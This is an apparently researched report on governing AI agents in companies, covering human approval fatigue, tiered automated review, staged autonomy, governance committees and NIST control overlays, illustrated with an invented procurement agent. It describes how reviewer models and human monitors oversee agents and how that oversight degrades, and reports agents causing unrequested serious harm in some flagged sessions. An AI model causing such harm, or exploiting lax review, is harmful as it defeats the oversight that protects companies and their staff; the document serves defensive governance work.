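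Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the reviewer model. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

A study of code review suggests that scrutiny also declines over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by agents in public software projects. They sorted the 11,429 reviews by how much experience each reviewer had at the time:

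| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9 percent | 42.4 percent |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2 percent | 5.6 percent |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Part of the increase in approvals could be justified, because developers updated all four of the main agents during the study and the agents' code may have improved. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. They consider habit the more likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers who became most approving also cut their comments the most. Approval of human programmers' code in the same projects fell over the same period. Reviewers also took longer to respond, 13.5 hours compared with 3.9, which may mean their backlog was growing.

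Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid too much. The blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues in which an automated aid sometimes failed to report a problem. People with the aid missed 41 percent of these problems, while people without one missed 3 percent. The post also cites experiments by Norman Mackworth, who found around 1950 that people watching for rare signals became much worse at detecting them within half an hour. An employee who spends two and a half hours a day reviewing payments, almost all of which are correct, has a similar task.

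### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users are more likely than new users to let an agent act without approving each step, but they still supervise it and interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with around 750 sessions. New users interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), and experienced users in about 9 percent.

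Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It argues that a legal requirement to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The data are consistent with a change of strategy but do not establish it, because experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Most interruptions had little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and another 17 percent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

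The agent can also stop by itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent is uncertain, but not when a convincing email has made it confident about something false.

Watching an agent and interrupting it when necessary works well in programming because people can test code and undo most changes. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. Completed payments often are. The procurement agent's 24-hour hold gives finance staff time to stop a payment, but they still have to check the list of waiting payments.

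Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to large decisions than to small ones. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests, though they may reject plans because they prefer a different approach rather than because they noticed a risk. Still, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) found a similar division of work in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, and each instruction led to around ten actions. If the procurement agent needs 4,000 tool calls a month, approving each one would mean 200 requests per working day. Approving each payment as a whole, with the evidence for it on one screen, is more realistic.

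### Making approvals count

Tencent has tried to design approval requests that people can judge. According to Rajah & Tann, its coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks for approval by default before it edits files, runs commands, makes network requests or uses external tools. It explains complex commands in plain English, and users can approve some kinds of action in advance. Automated monitoring also runs, and a suspicious command needs approval even if the user has already approved commands of that type.

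The plain explanations and the monitoring are sensible because they direct attention to the requests that matter. The default list is more questionable, because a coding agent edits files and runs commands constantly. A user who keeps the defaults may see the same stream of requests that Claude Code users learned to click through. The case study describes the design but gives no figures on how well Tencent's engineers check requests.

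A company can measure how carefully its own staff review an agent's actions. The May 2026 update of Singapore's framework recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, according to Baker McKenzie. If an employee approves payments in five seconds when a proper check takes three minutes, the approvals mean little. A low override rate is harder to interpret, since the employee may not be checking, or the agent may be doing good work.

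Planted errors can distinguish the two. Each month, the company could add a few fake payments to the queue, with details that a careful reviewer should notice and a block that stops any money from leaving. If the employee catches 18 out of 20, their true catch rate is probably between 68 and 99 percent. Yu and colleagues suggest other measures for code review that would also suit payments, such as rotating reviewers and having someone else look at long runs of approvals.

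Selective review also depends on choosing the right payments. Suppose ten of the 1,000 payments are wrong. A tired employee who checks all of them and catches 30 percent of the wrong ones stops three. An alert employee who checks only 80 payments and catches 80 percent of the wrong ones among them can match that only if the 80 include at least four of the ten. A random selection of 80 would include fewer than one on average, so the result depends on how well signs of risk, such as a new account or an unusual amount, identify the wrong payments. The company should also check a small random sample of the other 920 to find out what its selection misses.

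### A test of tiered execution

*Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a system that assigns tasks to three tiers on a commercial platform for managing chains of shops and similar businesses, and reports that most tasks needed little review. The evaluation covered 537 real tasks from four weeks of operation.

In the light tier, one AI model plans the task and a gateway checks each action against fixed rules. The standard tier adds a separate model that reviews the plan and can reject it. The full tier also has a model that checks the result and another that tries to repair failures. In any tier, the gateway can pause a risky action until a person confirms it.

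| Tier | Share of tasks | Successful tasks | Risky actions without review | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 54.7 percent | 92.1 percent | 1.2 percent | 8.4 seconds |
| Standard | 30.4 percent | 86.5 percent | 0.3 percent | 26.1 seconds |
| Full | 14.9 percent | 83.8 percent | 0.0 percent | 41.7 seconds |

Overall, the tiered system completed 88.9 percent of tasks at an average cost of 4.1 cents. Using the full process for every task cost 9.8 cents and completed fewer, 85.2 percent, partly because the extra steps caused some simple tasks to run out of time. The rates of unreviewed risky actions were almost the same, at 0.5 and 0.6 percent. Without the model that reviews plans, the rate rose to 6.3 percent.

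The study supports the claim that varying automated checks by risk can save money and time. It provides little evidence about human approval, because its "full" review means review by more AI models. Pan and Hou measured success, unreviewed risks, time, cost and recovery from failures, but not how often people confirmed an action or whether they were right to. A company can't conclude from this that 85 percent of its agent's work is safe without a person's approval.

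The safety figures are also imprecise. A rate of 0.5 percent is about three tasks out of 537. The full tier handled only about 80 tasks, and zero errors in 80 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4 percent. Weighting the three tiers by their share of tasks gives 0.75 percent instead of 0.5, although how the study counts risky actions might explain the difference. Pan and Hou built and tested the system themselves on one platform, and they plan a longer test with more than 2,400 tasks.

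Their method of assigning tiers deserves a closer look, since other companies might copy it. The risk score is:

R = 0.35 × operation + 0.25 × objects + 0.25 × crossing + 0.15 × failures

The four factors each range from 0 to 1 and represent the severity of the operation, the number of records it affects, whether it crosses a boundary between brands or locations, and how often similar tasks have recently failed. A score of up to 0.25 qualifies for the light tier, and a score above 0.60 is supposed to lead to full review.

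The most severe type of operation adds only 0.35 to the score. If such an operation affects a single record in one location and similar tasks have gone well, the total stays far below 0.60. The score also doesn't account for the amount of money involved, so payments of 5 and 5,000 dollars would score the same. The procurement agent would need a rule that sends certain actions to a person for approval, whatever their score.

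The published formula for choosing a tier also seems to contain a mistake. Read literally, it puts every task that changes data into the standard tier, however high the score. But the study describes full review for large batches of changes, and at least 78 of the tasks in the light tier were not simple queries. An AI model makes the initial choice of tier, which Pan and Hou estimate is wrong for about 3.4 percent of tasks. The system can move a task to a stricter tier after work on it starts, and the model doing the work cannot move it back. This is a good safeguard, but letting fixed rules make the initial choice, as the agencies advise, would be safer still.

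### Widening autonomy in stages

An agent's tier can change over time. The agencies advise extending autonomy gradually and withdrawing it after failures. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes four stages. The agent first only makes recommendations, then plans and works jointly with people, then carries out limited tasks alone under their review, and finally works more independently within set rules. Each step should depend on demonstrated reliability. The paper illustrates its proposal with an example but provides no evidence that agents managed in this way cause less harm.

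GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital services for the government, introduced coding agents in phases. Rajah & Tann report that in the first phase only GovTech's own employees could use them, only on low-risk systems and without external tools. This limited the possible damage while GovTech set up central logging and monitoring, developed a way to connect approved tools, tested its guardrails against attacks, and reduced the burden on the people who approve actions. GovTech widened access by allowing more users, systems and tools, which are often easier to control than a general level of "autonomy".

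In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues first-time acne prescriptions, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review, based on the number of patients. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From the 101st to the 500th patient, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

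The state's permission under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months unless the parties extend it. The agreement relaxes specific rules but explicitly does not endorse the technology. Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies under the laws it leaves in place.

An earlier Utah pilot set higher thresholds. Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, and physicians review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and retrospectively for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Despite this staged review, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot in April 2026. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and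 OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

Thresholds like these can rule out only fairly high error rates. If the first 100 cases contain no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and after 500 cases without an error, it could still be as high as 0.6 percent. The procurement agent would pass both thresholds within ten working days, probably before it had dealt with many unusual cases. To be reasonably confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 payments are wrong, the company would need about 3,000 payments in a row without an error, which would take three months.

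A possible plan for the procurement agent, again with invented figures, has three stages:

| Stage | Payments without approval | Human review | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | An employee releases every payment | 3,000 payments without a serious error |
| 2 | Up to 500 dollars, to accounts in use for at least a year | An employee releases the rest and checks the small payments the next day | Three more months without a serious error, and a successful test with fake invoices |
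| 3 | Up to 5,000 dollars, to confirmed accounts | An employee approves the riskiest 80 a month, and others check a weekly sample | None |

The plan is weak because it relies on reviewers for its evidence. During the first stage, an employee checks 50 payments a day, a kind of work that people do badly. If the employee overlooks most of the errors, the agent will appear reliable and gain more freedom. The company should also count errors found in other ways, such as through supplier complaints and the monthly comparison with bank statements, and use planted errors from the beginning.

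A good record also provides little evidence about the risk of deliberate fraud. A fraudster may try nothing for months, and the stages might even help one who waits until the checks loosen. The payment system should therefore keep refusing unconfirmed accounts at every stage.

Withdrawing autonomy should be faster than granting it. The agencies suggest rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, one payment to the wrong account could send the procurement agent back to the first stage until someone finds the cause. The agent should also lose some autonomy when its model is replaced, because payments made with the old model are weaker evidence about the new one.

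The company can return to the first stage only if employees who still know how to check an invoice can take on 46 more hours of review a month at short notice. According to Baker McKenzie, the update to Singapore's framework warns that staff may lose such skills when agents take over routine tasks. The employee who handles the riskiest 80 payments could also process a few ordinary invoices by hand each month to stay in practice.

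## What does a cross-functional governance committee do?

A cross-functional governance committee decides which AI agents an organisation may use, what access each one gets and when a person has to approve its actions. For example, it might have to judge whether 3,000 payments without a serious error are enough evidence to let a procurement agent pay small invoices without a person's approval. The purchasing department would welcome the saved time, but a fraud would cost the finance department money and give the security team weeks of work, so all three take part in the decision.

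According to Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic AI and the Looming Board-Level Security Crisis* (2025), companies often run agent projects within a single department and involve security, risk and legal staff too late or never. The paper recommends a council that meets monthly, reports to the board of directors every quarter and makes all decisions about agents. Palo Alto Networks sells security products for agents, and the paper draws on conversations with business leaders, so this is informed opinion rather than evidence.

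### Who sits on the committee

The company with the procurement agent might have seven voting members:

| Member | Contribution | A question about the procurement agent |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Knowledge of likely attacks and of the agent's access | Which keys could the agent find on its machine? |
| Engineering | Knowledge of how the agent works and fails | What does it do when the vendor database is down? |
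| Legal | Contracts, liability and regulation | Could an email from the agent commit the company to a purchase? |
| Privacy | Rules on personal data | How long may the logs keep the bank details of self-employed suppliers? |
| Risk | Comparison with the company's other risks | How much could the agent lose before anyone notices? |
| Business unit | The agent's purpose and value | Who would pay the invoices if the agent stopped? |
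| Staff representative | Effects on employees' work | Who has two and a half hours a day to check payments? |

The staff representative is optional, but useful here because the first stage of the plan depends on employees checking every payment.

Some guidance on committee size comes from AI ethics boards, which advise AI companies on the risks of their products or oversee some of their decisions. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) found that most of these boards had 10 to 20 members. Microsoft's had 20, and a short-lived one at Google had eight. Larger boards can handle more cases but find it harder to agree.

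Schuett and colleagues also warn that a board may be unable to act if it needs too large a majority or too many members present. If a committee on agents can't reach a decision, a new agent stays switched off, which is safe but may be costly. An agent that already has approval keeps running, even if its risks have grown, unless the approval has an expiry date.

The balance between members who focus on risk and members who argue for new opportunities also matters. In *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet studied a financial company they call FinCo, where the first group consistently outnumbered the second. In the table above, the security, legal, privacy and risk members all have reasons to look for problems, and nobody will blame them if an employee has to process an invoice by hand because an agent wasn't allowed to. A chair who is responsible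 for both costs and losses, such as the chief operating officer, could correct some of this imbalance.

### Which decisions belong to whom

A council that made every decision, as Palo Alto Networks suggests, would soon have too much to do in a company with hundreds of agents. A more practical division, with invented limits, might be:

- A department and its security contact approve agents that only read non-sensitive data and use tools from an approved list. The committee checks a sample each quarter.
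- The committee decides on agents that can spend money, change important records or write to people outside the company. It also decides on exceptions to company policy and requests for wider access.
- The board sets the loss that the company will tolerate. It also decides on any agent that could pay out more than 1 million dollars a month without a person's approval.
- The security officer on duty can suspend any agent immediately and explain the decision to the committee afterwards.

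Under this division, the committee could approve the first stage of the procurement agent's plan, in which an employee releases every payment. The board would have to decide on the third stage, in which the agent could make about 920 payments a month without prior approval, each of up to 5,000 dollars, for a monthly total of up to 4.6 million dollars.

### From application to expiry

The process starts with an intake form, which works best if its questions are factual. An applicant may not know whether an agent is "high-risk" but will know whether it can send money. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar method for the company's generative AI products. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that apply.

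The answers determine the agent's risk tier and therefore who reviews it. EY's *Six steps to enhance agentic AI governance* gives two examples. The developer of an agent that assists with documents declares that the agent does nothing prohibited or high-risk. For a system of agents that reconciles accounts, the owner of the system or the business process completes a risk assessment. Since most agents perform actions from several autonomy tiers, the most serious action should determine who reviews the agent. The procurement agent mostly reads email and matches invoices, but it needs a committee review because it makes payments.

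The application also creates an entry in the company's agent register. To keep the register complete, the company can issue login credentials only to agents with a register number, and can compare the register with its bills for AI services to find agents that employees set up without asking.

Each agent also needs a risk owner, the named person who answers for its risks and outcomes. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) advises against splitting the ultimate responsibility for AI risk between several executives, because this can dilute it. The same reasoning applies to a single agent. The risk owner should control the budget that would bear a loss and have the authority to suspend the agent, because otherwise they would be blamed for risks they cannot control.

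Approval covers the agent as it was at the time of the review. Info-Tech Research Group's *Govern enterprise AI agents while preserving innovation* recommends continuous governance instead of one-off approval because an agent's permissions and behaviour can change while it is in use. These events should reopen a decision:

- The vendor replaces the model or changes the agent's standing instructions.
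- The agent gets a new tool, a new data source or wider permissions.
- The agent causes an incident or nearly causes one.
- The work changes, for example because the agent starts paying suppliers in another country.
- The risk owner leaves or changes jobs.
- The approval expires.

A company that rents its agent may not notice when the vendor changes the model, so its contract should require the vendor to give notice. Vendors may update their models every few weeks, which is too often for a full review each time. The company could rerun the agent's tests automatically after each update and refer the update to the committee only if a test fails or the agent is allowed to act without approval.

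### The procurement agent's review

Suppose the head of purchasing applies to start the first stage of the plan. She also asks to give the agent access to the contract archive so it can check invoiced prices against agreed ones. The form shows that the agent makes payments and reads external email, so the application goes to the committee.

Before the meeting, an engineer and a security specialist run the company's eight tests for the agent. Seven pass. The eighth fails because the payment system, which should hold the second of two $4,000 payments on the same order, releases both when the requests arrive at the same moment. The privacy officer notices that nobody has set a limit on how long to keep the logs. The staff representative points out that the accounts team doesn't have time to check every payment.

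The committee approves the first stage on three conditions. The engineers must fix the payment system and repeat the test before the agent starts, two employees must share the checking, and the company must delete the logs after 18 months unless investigators need them. The financial controller becomes the risk owner.

The committee refuses the agent access to the contract archive, which contains every supplier's prices and discounts, because none of the eight requirements would stop the agent from sending one supplier's terms to another. It suggests that the purchasing system copy the agreed price into each purchase order and the gateway show the agent only the order that matches the invoice. The agent can then check prices without opening a contract.

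The refusal goes into the register with its reason, so that purchasing knows what would have to change before it applies again:

| Field | Entry for the procurement agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Match invoices to purchase orders and prepare payments |
| Risk owner | Financial controller (by name) |
| Model and vendor | Exact version, with the date of the last change |
| Access | Supplier mailbox, matching purchase orders, vendor records, payment system |
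| Current limits | An employee releases every payment |
| Conditions | Repeated test for simultaneous payments; two reviewers; deletion of logs after 18 months |
| Refused | Contract archive. Purchasing may reapply if tests show that the agent cannot pass contract terms to outsiders |
| Approval | March 1, expires August 31 |

Two months later, after 2,000 payments, the vendor replaces the model. The engineers repeat the eight tests, and all of them pass. But the tests cover the systems around the model and show little about how well the new model reads invoices. The financial controller therefore restarts the count toward 3,000 payments, which delays the second stage by two months. The delay may frustrate purchasing, but the agent can keep working because an employee still releases every payment.

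### The three lines of defence

The committee works alongside a common way of dividing responsibility for risk, the three lines of defence. Schuett describes the version by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body:

- The first line is the team that provides a product or service and manages its risks from day to day. For the procurement agent, this is the purchasing and engineering staff who run it.
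- The second line is the risk function, usually together with legal and compliance staff. It advises the team that runs the agent, monitors its work and challenges its decisions.
- The third line is internal audit, which independently checks whether the others are managing risk properly. It reports to the board rather than to management.

The committee has members from both the team that runs the agent and the risk function. The institute counts both groups as management, so the committee's approval is a management decision even if most members work in risk or compliance. Internal auditors can attend meetings but should not vote, because they would later have to audit their own decision.

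In this model, the risk function may see only what the team running the agent chooses to show it, and the committee has the same problem if it relies on presentations. Giving the risk function direct access to the gateway's logs would help. An internal auditor could also pick 20 active agent accounts from the company's login system and look for them in the register. If any are missing, the committee has probably never reviewed those agents.

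According to *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), auditors should examine whether the three lines themselves work. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) adds that internal audit can give the board a more accurate picture of risk and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Without such a contact, an engineer who believes the committee has ignored a danger would have to complain to the committee itself.

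Agents can also blur the division between the lines. IBM's *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions* (2026) covers both risk managers supervising agents and risk managers using agents themselves. A risk department that runs its own agent has the same interest in a favourable review as purchasing does, so someone else should challenge its use of the agent.

### Central, federated or built into software releases

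A central committee applies the same standard to every agent and can see when two departments' agents affect each other. It can also become a bottleneck. If the committee meets once a quarter and requests arrive at random times, they wait 6.5 weeks on average. A request sent back once for more information waits an average of 19.5 weeks.

In a federated arrangement, committees in regions or business units handle most cases and pass the serious ones upward. These committees know the work better, but may interpret the same rule differently. FinCo, for example, had regional committees that met monthly for low- and medium-risk cases and a corporate committee that met quarterly for high-risk ones. Innovation still stalled, according to van der Meulen and colleagues, who interviewed 17 of the company's leaders in 2025. A low-risk agent prototype with no sensitive data took six months to get approval.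 Employees also needed permission from both the legal team and a committee to use an internal chatbot the company had built for safe experiments. Many went back to unauthorised tools, which became more widely used than before the committees existed.

FinCo's experience suggests that moving decisions to regional committees does not help much if every case still needs a meeting. Another highly regulated organisation in the same research reserved full committee review for high-risk projects. Medium-risk projects could go ahead on platforms with built-in controls, and low-risk ones with approved tools. Staff reviewed short intake forms without waiting for a meeting and reassessed projects later in case their risk had changed.

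Rules built into the software release process could go further by blocking the installation of any agent that has no register number, risk owner or recent test results. This check takes seconds and works the same way every time. But it can verify only that a test exists and has the right result, not whether the test covers the real danger or whether purchasing needs the contract archive at all.

A company can also place a risk specialist in the team that builds the agent. At another financial firm in the study by van der Meulen and colleagues, a risk officer attended all of a data platform team's operations meetings, and the team later passed a full audit with no findings. But risk staff who work closely with a project can come to share its goals, and Schuett lists this lack of independence among the weaknesses of the three lines. An embedded specialist is therefore better suited to helping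 a team prepare its application than to approving it.

A mixture makes sense for the company with the procurement agent. The release system can check every agent, departments can approve the simple ones, and a central committee can review the few that move money. Constellation Research's *The CEO’s AI Dashboard, Part 5* cautions against copying another company's arrangement too closely, because companies still have little shared experience with agents and differ in their data, their regulation and how much risk they will accept.

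### What bodies at large companies can block

Several large companies have published the powers of comparable bodies. Most of these bodies review AI models and products before release, which is a different task from approving an agent in an accounts department, but their powers show how much authority companies are willing to give such a committee.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Council holds quarterly oversight meetings. The company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council, and its members are vice presidents from all areas of the business. A separate Office of Responsible AI works with product teams on "sensitive uses", such as systems that could affect someone's access to healthcare. Between July 2025 and June 2026, this programme handled more than 450 cases, and over 30 percent of them involved agents or similar systems. When Microsoft deploys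 another company's AI application, restricted uses cannot go ahead. The Office of Responsible AI defines these uses, according to the company's answers in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The group also reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, and advises on whether the model is safe enough to release (OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power, because it can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments*, 2025). When OpenAI made this committee independent, it named Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, as chair, and the other members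 included a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony (OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*).

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with its policy on catastrophic risks. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. If it decides to proceed partly because its models add little to the risk from other companies' AI, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an external review of these reports and has had to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

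| Company | Body | Power to block |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI | Defines restricted uses, which cannot go ahead when Microsoft deploys outside AI applications |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | None; leadership can reject its advice |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Can delay a model's release |
| Anthropic | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can withhold approval of a risk report in the case described above |
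| Meta | Oversight Board | Can overrule decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram |

Meta's Oversight Board is legally separate from the company. It was the only board that could make binding decisions when Schuett and colleagues compared AI ethics boards in 2023, and its decisions concern social media posts.

### Objections to committees

What happened at FinCo is good evidence for the complaint that committees are slow. Bain's *How control functions can enable AI ambition at scale* attributes such delays to risk staff seeing a project only at the final approval, when they lack the information to weigh its value against its risk and so ask more questions or play it safe. Involving them earlier and approving simple cases automatically can reduce the delay. Van der Meulen and colleagues also suggest tracking the time to a decision alongside the number of incidents. Some delay is worth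 accepting for an agent that makes payments, because a month of manual processing costs far less than a large fraud.

Committees may also lack authority. Management can dissolve an internal board or ignore its advice. Google closed an external AI council a week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. Even if a contract makes an outside board's decisions binding, the company can still disobey them, although it may be liable if it does.

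A committee that oversees agents can have firmer control because agents need credentials. If the login system and the gateway accept only registered agents with a current approval, a department cannot ignore the committee's refusal. Executives can still order an exception, but the register would show who ordered it.

Committee members may approve something that none of them can test, which is a serious problem because current evaluation methods are limited. The committee can avoid part of this problem by basing its approval on hard controls instead of predicted behaviour. Info-Tech Research Group similarly recommends restricting what an agent can reach rather than trying to control how its model behaves. For harms that no hard control covers, such as disclosing prices, the committee must either rely on imperfect tests or refuse access, as it did with the contract archive.

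Finally, seven people who approve an agent together may each feel less responsible than one person would. Schuett quotes a similar criticism of the three lines, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Departments may also check less themselves because they expect the committee to catch problems. Naming a risk owner helps, as long as that person signs the approval and can refuse to. The minutes should also record how each member voted and what evidence they saw. Some diffusion of responsibility will remain, since a financial controller may find it hard to object when six colleagues are in favour.

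### Do such bodies change outcomes?

There is no direct evidence that governance committees reduce the harm from AI agents. Most of the relevant research concerns older forms of oversight, and much of it measures whether companies have adopted them rather than whether they work.

The three lines of defence model is widely used. Schuett cites a 2015 survey by Huibers in which 75 percent of internal audit professionals said their organisation used it, and a 2021 survey by Bantleon and colleagues in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in which the figure was 88 percent. But he found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. It did not prevent past corporate scandals, although some companies may have applied it badly. Researchers can't easily run a controlled experiment, and companies apply the model so differently that they are hard to compare.

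The evidence for internal audit is somewhat better. Carcello and colleagues surveyed the heads of internal audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared business units within the same company. Managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. The sample is small, and managers can perceive a decline in risk even when the risk hasn't fallen. Other studies that Schuett cites link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better prevention and detection of fraud, which is more relevant to an agent that pays invoices.

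Regulators paid more attention to board-level risk committees after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. The spread of these committees since then is weak evidence that they work, because many companies may have set them up to satisfy regulators. Companies with and without one are also hard to compare, since large and heavily regulated firms are more likely to have one and differ from other firms in many other ways.

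The evidence on AI ethics boards consists mostly of individual cases. Schuett and colleagues mention that an internal committee at DeepMind played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Axon announced its plans before its board had a chance to advise on them.

Written commitments can affect AI developers' decisions, at least while they remain in force. In August 2026, OpenAI rated an unreleased model called Astra as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its framework had committed it to pausing development at that level, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the company's first such pause in response to safety concerns. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of one type on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI was also under pressure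 at the time because of a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the framework may not have been the only reason for these decisions.

A company can change its own rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it removed its policy's original language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It argued that if it alone paused, less careful competitors could take the lead. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep a promise the company would not follow. They also point out that Anthropic still mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The company has reported some of its own lapses, including safety evaluations in 2024 that were three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for finding out what a model can do.

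The best evidence on speed comes from earlier work by the MIT research centre that studied FinCo. Organisations that relied on a few basic principles instead of comprehensive policies took half as long to make complex decisions, and their teams identified new opportunities three times as often. These figures do not measure safety, and well-run companies may simply be better at both policy and decisions.

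A company is unlikely to learn much about whether its committee works from its own incident count. Suppose its agents cause one serious incident every two years on average, and the committee cuts that rate in half. Over four years, the company would expect one incident instead of two, a difference that could easily be luck. It could instead count the unregistered agents that auditors find and check how many of the committee's conditions are still in force. It could also submit a test application with a known flaw, such as a harmless-looking reporting agent whose access key also allows payments, and see whether the committee notices.

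## How are existing security frameworks extended to agents?

A company that already follows a security framework can keep most of its controls and work out how each one applies to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this over treating AI security as a separate discipline, because AI runs on ordinary computers and networks, and its security problems become hard to tell apart from other IT problems as it spreads through an organisation. Existing frameworks also contain proven practices, such as identity management and defence in depth (several overlapping layers of protection). Agents make conventional weaknesses more dangerous, so companies need to fix those weaknesses anyway.

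The PocketOS case supports this view. The key's excessive permissions and the badly placed backups would have been dangerous even without AI, and a specialist team that studied only the model could have missed both.

The agencies also acknowledge that rules designed for people do not always work for agents, and that the relevant standards are immature. Many office procedures rely on human judgment. An employee who receives an odd request to change a supplier's bank details may ask a colleague about it, even if no rule requires it. A company extending its framework has to find the controls that depend on such judgment and replace the judgment with explicit checks.

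### How a control overlay works

The most detailed work on adapting controls comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for all kinds of computer systems. US federal agencies must use it, and many companies do so voluntarily. Each control has a code, such as AC-06 for least privilege, where AC stands for access control. Some controls contain blanks, called parameters, which each organisation fills in. NIST also publishes baselines, ready-made sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact.

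A control overlay is a standard set of security controls adapted to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and set parameter values. Each organisation then doesn't have to interpret the whole catalogue alone.

In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an outline of an overlay for predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts when a machine will need repairs. Each entry would state whether a control is in the moderate baseline, when in the system's life the control applies, what it assumes, how to adapt it and which attacks it addresses. The entry for AC-06 keeps the original requirement and adds an explanation that the organisation should determine the minimum access for models and automated processes as well as for people.

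The outline's summary table adds explanation to all 11 of its sample controls and recommends parameters for one, on vulnerability scanning, but it adds no new requirements. This fits the agencies' view that existing controls mostly carry over. But the sample is incomplete, and predictive AI is an easier case because it can usually take a much narrower range of actions than an agent. The outline also lists nearly 50 other controls that NIST might include, but none is from the catalogue's identification and authentication family, where agents will probably need more changes.

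NIST assumes that an organisation adopting an overlay already has a working security programme and has implemented the whole moderate baseline. A small company that adopted only the overlay would be missing many basic protections.

### NIST has not yet published an agent overlay

NIST's project page listed no overlay for agents as of its last update on October 20, 2026. The project began publicly on August 14, 2025, with a concept paper (NIST, 2025) that proposed overlays for five cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The January outline combined the two agent cases in one volume, which was to be released last.

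NIST planned to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In October, only the January outline was available for download on the page, so the project seems to be behind schedule and the agent volume may be late too.

The project also has a new name, because an executive order of September 29, 2026 requires US executive agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that the project's abbreviation changed from COSAiS to COSIS and that documents published earlier keep their wording. The "SI agents" on that page are the same two use cases as before. The change could confuse readers of the catalogue, where SI already stands for "System and Information Integrity". The control SI-04, for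 example, covers the monitoring of any computer system.

A company already using an agent can't wait until 2027, but it can write its own entries in the same format. NIST expects organisations to use the overlays alongside its AI Risk Management Framework, adopting as many or as few of the suggestions as they need.

### Extending the controls on one permission

The procurement agent's permission to make payments of up to 5,000 dollars is a good place to start. The company would go through the catalogue's controls on access (AC), identification and authentication (IA), and audit (AU), and compare what they already require with what the agent needs:

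| Control | What it already covers | What the company must add |
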